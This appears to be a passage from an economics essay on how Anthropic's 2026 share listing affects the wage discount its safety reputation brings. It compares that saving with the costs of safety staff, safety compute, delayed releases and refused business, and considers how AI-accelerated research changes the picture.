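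Anthropic's legal structure gives employees some collective power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the company's directors. Staff other than the founders receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors blocked a profitable release, the founders and employees, who would have the most to lose financially, could combine against the trust. Employees who put safety first could also refuse to join the founders.

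Safety can benefit shareholders. Mills points out that Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the American app store after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A serious accident could also destroy much of the company's value. Shares therefore give staff a reason to support precautions that customers reward or that prevent a disaster the company would have to pay for, but to oppose those that mainly protect outsiders.

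### When money weakens the moral motive

In the theories discussed so far, money either attracts people who don't care about the mission or changes what those who do care have to lose. Money could also change the motives of people who came for the mission, an effect known as crowding out.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered two explanations of how this might happen. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the employer knows more about the job than the worker does, so a large reward can make her suspect that the job is unpleasant or that her employer doubts her commitment. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), people do good partly to show others, or themselves, that they are good. Payment interferes with this because an observer can't tell whether someone acted on principle or for the money.

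The second explanation fits a careful AI developer well. Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year for people to be certain that she works for the mission. Observers judge her by her colleagues. A simplified version of what the job does for her image is

m × (j − k)

Here m is the $100,000, j is the share of the developer's staff who observers think are there for the mission, and k is the same share at its rival. If j is 80% and k is 20%, working for the careful developer is worth $60,000 to her in reputation alone. If the listing leads observers to think that only 40% of her colleagues are there for the mission, that value falls to $20,000. She would then want $40,000 more in pay, even if her own views had not changed.

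Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested the idea in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* Participants raised money for a charity by pressing keys, and some were also paid themselves. Payment made people work harder in private but had little effect when others could see them. Choosing an employer is public, so an AI researcher may react more like the participants who were observed. But the payments were small, and nobody has shown how a $10 million reward affects moral motives.

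Amodei appears to understand the value of these beliefs. He told a podcast in February 2026 that he spent a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). He thought the company had given everyone faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, losing that faith would raise Anthropic's wage bill. That faith will be harder to maintain when some employees have $100 million and others have just arrived.

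### What rich employees can afford

Wealth, like high pay, makes it easier for people to give up income for their principles. Employees who have already sold shares might therefore accept larger wage discounts than they did when they joined.

Employees who become rich from their shares can also afford to stop working or start something of their own. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their annual earnings by only about 1% of the prize. At that rate, someone who sold $4.5 million of shares would earn about $45,000 a year less. However, most lottery winners have ordinary jobs, and they don't have friends who became rich at the same time and might fund a new research organisation with them.

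Savings make an employee's threat to resign more believable, which puts pressure on the company to be careful. Her influence may therefore change during her time there. While most of her shares are unvested, leaving is very expensive. Once she has received and sold most of them, she can object without risking much. If the employees with little to lose are also the senior ones, this could help safety considerably, provided they haven't already left.

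Pledges to give shares away might also weaken the founders' interest in the share price. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. If a safety decision reduced the company's value by 1%, a founder with $20 billion in equity who keeps the pledge would personally lose $40 million instead of $200 million.

The other $160 million would come out of what he could give to charity. If he cares about those causes as much as about his own spending, the pledge replaces a selfish reason to favour revenue with an altruistic one and leaves his interest in the share price unchanged. It might even make a costly precaution harder to justify, because he can tell himself that the money would have saved lives.

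The founders could also change their minds. Canelakes (2026) stresses in her title that the pledge is *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Until they hand over the shares, it is weaker evidence of their motives than a completed gift would be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that they have already realised nearly $2 billion from the listing, or more than $250 million each, so further gains can add little to their personal comfort.

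Anthropic's donation-matching programme also gives employees who want to do good a larger stake in the company's success than their own shares do. It adds up to $3 for every $1 an employee gives, so a gift of $1 million in shares can bring a charity $4 million. If the share price halves, the charity gets $2 million less, although the employee's own gift loses only $500,000 in value.

### OpenAI's letter and exit terms

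OpenAI's staff have shown that employees with shares can help overturn a board's decision. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the board's independent members held no shares. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within a week, and most of the board left.

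At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so many employees had a strong financial reason to want him back.

Staff had other reasons to sign too. The board had explained very little, many of them admired Altman, and Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who left. The share sale also can't explain the whole letter, because OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so at least 325 signatories had joined that year. Few of these newer employees are likely to have had vested shares to sell, although they did hold unvested shares that would lose value if the company collapsed. The board also didn't say it had dismissed Altman over safety, so staff were not clearly choosing money over caution. But the board had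 no financial interest in OpenAI and could not enforce its decision against employees who did, and Anthropic's trust could face the same problem.

Shares can also affect safety by discouraging former staff from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

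Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises.

When a developer can take back vested shares from former employees who criticise it, candidates can learn less from its reputation, even if it never uses that power. Suppose a departing researcher has $2 million in vested shares. She will criticise the company only if speaking out is worth more than $2 million to her, so candidates learn almost nothing from her silence. A candidate who knows about the terms should also value the company's shares below their market price, because she could lose them by speaking out.

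Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and had never tied them to vested shares. Someone who refuses severance gives up an extra payment, whereas OpenAI's staff risked losing shares they already owned.

### When the advantage should survive

A careful developer should keep its hiring advantage when it pays in shares if enough of its candidates would accept the same offer in cash. This is more likely if the company is publicly listed, because the price of a new recruit's shares already reflects what investors expect, and she can sell them once they vest, subject to any trading restrictions. If she still accepts less than a rival offers, she is more likely to be doing it for the mission.

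Shares also need to vest in small, frequent instalments. If one instalment is worth a month's pay, an employee who loses confidence in the company can leave before the next one without forfeiting much, so her decision to stay is some evidence of her confidence. It is very weak evidence if she would lose several years' pay by leaving. After a large rise in the share price, small instalments alone won't keep that loss low, so a developer might also have to make later grants smaller or release some shares early.

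People who leave must be able to criticise the company without losing their vested shares. The staff who make safety decisions should also have less to gain from a release than the average Anthropic employee, or answer to people who have nothing to gain from it and whom shareholders can't easily overrule. Otherwise a developer could hire people who care about safety and then pay them in a way that makes them lose money by being cautious.

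For most of Anthropic's history, its recruits could reasonably hope to get rich by joining, but that hope is weaker now. To repeat its roughly fourfold rise from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion, the company would have to be worth more than $6 trillion, well above Apple, which Fore ranks as the most valuable listed company at $5.12 trillion. People who take a pay cut to join Anthropic in 2027 will therefore show more clearly what its reputation for safety is worth than those who did so in 2025.

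## How much of the cost of safety the saving covers

If an employer pays its staff W in total at a wage discount of d, their best outside offers add up to W/(1 − d). The employer therefore saves

W × d / (1 − d)

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they accepted 10% less than their outside offers, the same people would have cost $1.89 billion at those offers, so the company saved about $190 million. Its revenue was $17 billion, or $184 million a day, so the saving for the whole quarter was about one day's revenue.

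Nobody has measured d at Anthropic, so every discount in the table is an assumption. A discount of 5% to 10% seemed most likely for ordinary jobs with a social purpose, and 25% is Stern's early estimate of the discount for research freedom. The last column applies the discount only to researchers, on the assumption that they receive 60% of all pay.

| Discount | Saving if it applies to everyone | Share of revenue | Saving if it applies only to researchers |
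|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 million | 0.5% | $54 million |
| 10% | $190 million | 1.1% | $110 million |
| 15% | $300 million | 1.8% | $180 million |
| 25% | $570 million | 3.3% | $340 million |

The largest saving, from a 25% wage discount, is about the same as Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. If the company has that discount, its loss would have been about twice as large without it.

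Matching employees' donations cost Anthropic $2.0 billion in the same quarter. The programme may be one reason people accept lower pay, but it cost more than ten times what a 10% discount saved. The charge was non-cash and may be smaller in other quarters, but it could easily exceed the wage saving again.

### What longer stays are worth

If a reputation for safety keeps people from leaving, the saving in a quarter is roughly

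P × f × c

Here P is the quarter's payroll, f is the fall in the annual departure rate, and c is the cost of one departure, measured in years of the departing employee's pay. If safety explained all of Anthropic's lead in retention in SignalFire's figures, f would be one percentage point compared with DeepMind and seven compared with OpenAI.

In the earlier examples, c is half a year's pay, which may be too low for a researcher. Suppose her work is worth twice her pay, her job stays empty for four months after she leaves, and her successor works at half speed for another four. The vacancy costs the company four months' pay, because it saves her salary but loses twice as much in work. The successor's slow start costs another four. If recruitment costs three months' pay, the total is 11 months' pay.

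A departing researcher may also take knowledge to a rival. If one in 15 takes a method that costs Anthropic 0.1% of a quarter's revenue, the loss is $17 million. Averaged over all 15 departures, that adds $1.1 million each, or most of a year's average pay. A reasonable range for c is therefore half a year to two years of pay.

Longer stays save Anthropic between $9 million a quarter, with the lowest values of f and c, and $240 million, with the highest. If f is four percentage points and c is one year's pay, the saving is $68 million, about a third of what a 10% wage discount saves. The figure for 2027 could be near the bottom of the range, because unvested shares will keep many people at Anthropic whatever they think of its safety record.

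### What better people are worth

The benefit of hiring better researchers at the same pay depends on how much faster they make the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Research needs both, because researchers devise the experiments worth running and need computing power to find out which of their ideas work.

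Suppose a reputation for safety attracts better people and raises effective labour by a fraction x. A rival could make the same progress by buying more computing power instead. If it spends K on research computing, the extra would cost

K × ((1 + x)^1.22 − 1)

where 1.22 is 0.55 divided by 0.45. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without pay and donation matching, that leaves $13.8 billion, most of it probably for computing. If $5 billion of this went on research, better people would be worth the following amounts.

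| Rise in effective labour | Extra computing with the same effect | Value per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | $61 million |
| 3% | 3.7% | $180 million |
| 10% | 12.4% | $620 million |

A 3% improvement in researcher quality is worth about as much as a 10% discount on everyone's pay. Raising quality can be worth more than lowering wages because a discount saves a fraction of payroll, while better researchers make better use of computing power, which costs several times as much as payroll. Hiring researchers who would otherwise have worked for a rival also slows the rival's research, which the formula leaves out.

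The saving is plausibly between nothing and about $600 million a quarter. It could be negative if the company turned away able people who didn't share its mission.

This benefit is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what the company would have discovered with its next-best candidates. Researchers' stated reasons for joining are also unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates will praise a safety practice because Anthropic wants people who fit its culture. The companies those candidates turn down would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters in hiring.

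Outsiders also lack data on how fast a developer's research is moving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods, but could not publish them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even if published, those estimates would not have shown how much of the progress came from people who joined because of safety.

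### Safety staff and computing power

A wage discount of d can pay for a safety team that costs up to d/(1 − d) of payroll. A 10% discount covers a team costing 11% of payroll, which at average pay is about 590 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. A 25% discount covers one costing a third of payroll.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no number. If safety staff account for 5% to 15% of payroll, they cost $85 million to $255 million a quarter. The extra cost of safety is somewhat lower, because a careless company would also employ people to stop fraud and make its models reliable.

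EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

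If research computing costs $3.5 billion to $7 billion a quarter, 6% of it is $210 million to $420 million. Monitoring customers' use of the models is probably an additional cost, since those checks run when a customer sends a request. If the computing to serve customers costs $6 billion and monitoring adds 1% to 5%, that is another $60 million to $300 million.

These calculations assume that safety work uses chips at the average price. But Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term computing, almost three times its payroll, and told investors that short-term computing cost significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts, as Rijo reports. If safety experiments force the company to rent more chips at short notice, the experiments cost more than calculated here.

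Anthropic expects the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to shift if developers coordinate to slow down. Safety would presumably then get a larger share of research spending. At 20% of a $5 billion quarterly research budget, safety would cost $1 billion a quarter, and a 10% wage discount would cover less than a fifth of that.

### Delayed releases

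Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", as Fore reports. He did not say how much.

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for four months, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. The company's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or about 3% a week. At that rate, falling one week behind costs 3% of a quarter's revenue, about $500 million. No single model produces all the growth, but if a tenth of it depended on the withheld models, each week's delay would cost about $50 million a quarter, and 17 weeks would cost $850 million. This estimate may be too low, because revenue grew faster in the second quarter, when Anthropic was still holding the models back.

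It could also be too high. Anthropic was short of computing power, and a popular new model would have needed a lot of it. The company also kept using the models itself. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A developer that delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

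It would lose both if it paused development. Anthropic refuses to slow down alone on the grounds that a halt by one company would just change who leads. No plausible wage discount would change that decision.

A company that loses its lead may also have to charge less. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have contributed. That is slightly more than a 25% wage discount saves. If caution weakened the company's products enough to force equally large price cuts again, the lost revenue would cancel the whole saving.

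### Refused business

The contract at stake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, according to Anthropic's July 2025 announcement. A 10% wage discount saves more than seven times as much.

The supply-chain designation was more dangerous, because it could drive away other customers. If those who left accounted for 1.1% of revenue, the lost sales would equal what a 10% wage discount saves. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's level of sales, that averages about $850 million a quarter for each. Losing one customer of that size would reduce revenue by more than a 25% wage discount saves.

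The refusal also brought in customers, since the Claude app reached first place in the American app store afterwards. At $20 a month, about 420,000 new subscribers would replace the revenue from the Pentagon contract. Many people who download the app never pay, so its ranking doesn't show whether Anthropic gained that many. Revenue kept growing while the dispute was in the courts, but it might have grown faster without the designation.

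If a refusal attracts more business than it loses, it isn't a safety cost at all, and any wage saving is an extra gain.

Fried also reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. At the third quarter's level of sales, turning them all away would cost between $850 million and $1.2 billion a quarter, at least four times what a 10% wage discount saves. Some outside experts think much of this use is distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one. Stopping distillation would protect Anthropic's lead, so the lost revenue overstates the cost of turning these customers away.

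Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a company doesn't have to pay for chips to serve customers it turns away. If half of Anthropic's revenue goes to serving customers, it would have to lose 2.2% of that revenue, or about two days' sales a quarter, to offset the saving from a 10% wage discount. While it is renting extra chips at high prices, turning away its least profitable customers might cost it almost nothing.

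### The costs compared

Each row of the table compares one cost with the $190 million that a 10% discount on everyone's pay would save. The staff, computing and delay estimates depend on the assumptions above. The last four rows show lost revenue, so the lost profit would be smaller.

| Safety cost | Amount per quarter | Share the saving covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | $85–255 million | 74% to all |
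| Computing for safety research | $210–420 million | 45–90% |
| Monitoring customers' use | $60–300 million | 63% to all |
| Four-month delay affecting a tenth of growth | $850 million | 22% |
| Pentagon contract | up to $25 million | all |
| One of the five largest customers | $850 million | 22% |
| All customers who break the rules | $850 million–1.2 billion | 16–22% |

The company can spend the saving only once, so I compare it with the combined cost of staff, safety research and monitoring, which is between $355 million and $975 million a quarter. The saving covers between a fifth and a half of that total. If the wage discount applied only to researchers, the saving would cover between 12% and 32%.

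Adding $68 million for longer stays and $180 million for researchers who are 3% better raises the total benefit to about $440 million. This total is too high because all three benefits depend on the same preference. Even this overestimate would cover only about half of the revenue lost in the example of a delay.

For any developer, the loss of revenue that cancels the wage saving, as a share of total revenue, is

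(P/R) × d / (1 − d)

where P is payroll and R is revenue. Anthropic's payroll is now a tenth of its revenue, so even a small loss of sales cancels the saving. A young company with large staff costs and few customers has more to gain. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion. If its payroll was $500 million at the time, a 10% discount was worth 4% of revenue, almost four times its share a year later.

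### Computing grows faster than payroll

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That would cover its payroll for about 130 years at the third quarter's rate. According to Fried, payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either company can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. A payment of that size would cover more than five months of Anthropic's payroll.

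If safety research keeps its share of research computing, its cost will grow with the computing budget, while the wage saving will grow no faster than payroll. If payroll rose by half and research computing doubled each year, a 10% wage discount that covered 63% of the cost of safety research at the start would cover 47% after one year and 35% after two. Cheaper chips would slow this decline. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term computing at a lower price.

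The saving may grow more slowly than payroll, because a growing company runs out of the people who care most about safety. If Anthropic doubled its payroll to $3.4 billion a quarter but could then get a wage discount of only 5%, it would save about $180 million a quarter, slightly less than before.

### When AI does more of the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It draws on interviews with about 15 employees and internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

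The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be different.

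A delay sets a developer back further when progress is faster. If models improve twice as fast as before, a developer that pauses for four months gives up as much improvement as eight months used to bring, but its saving on wages over those four months is unchanged.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If he is right, that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration, and money saved on pay matters less than access to computing.

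Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He relied on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, and he assumed that each line was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

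How AI changes the value of good researchers depends on whether it multiplies their work or replaces it. If AI doubles every researcher's output, a team that is 10% better still produces 10% more, and the extra output is worth more because there is more computing power to use it on. If AI does a separate part of the work on its own, better researchers improve only the rest, and in Greenblatt's model the benefit then shrinks quickly.

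| Share of research labour that AI supplies alone | Extra progress from people who are 10% better |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Half | 2.7% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

In late 2026 AI still mainly made people more productive in the areas that mattered most. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". This may soon change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's own data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

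### Fewer researchers, each more important

With AI doing more of the work, a developer might need to hire only 200 of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example, instead of 500. It would get a larger discount on each salary, but its total saving would fall from $50 million to $32 million a year.

Keeping each researcher becomes more valuable when fewer people do the work. If 200 people do what 500 used to do, each departure removes 0.5% of the research team's capacity instead of 0.2%. At the same departure rate, fewer people leave, so the company loses the same share of its capacity each year. But that share is worth more when research moves faster, and someone who knows a larger part of the research can take more knowledge to a rival. AI could reduce the loss by keeping detailed records and helping a successor catch up.

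Rivals will also offer more to people who can change which developer leads. Loyalty can keep these people from leaving only if the pay they would give up for safety rises with those offers, and nobody has measured whether it does.

AI that replaces researchers would also weaken the threat of resignation. A developer that cuts back on safety today risks losing people it needs, but AI agents can't leave for a competitor. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic will have less need for the people its reputation attracts. Until then, the few researchers who still decide how its models are trained could have more influence over how cautious the company is than thousands of employees had before.
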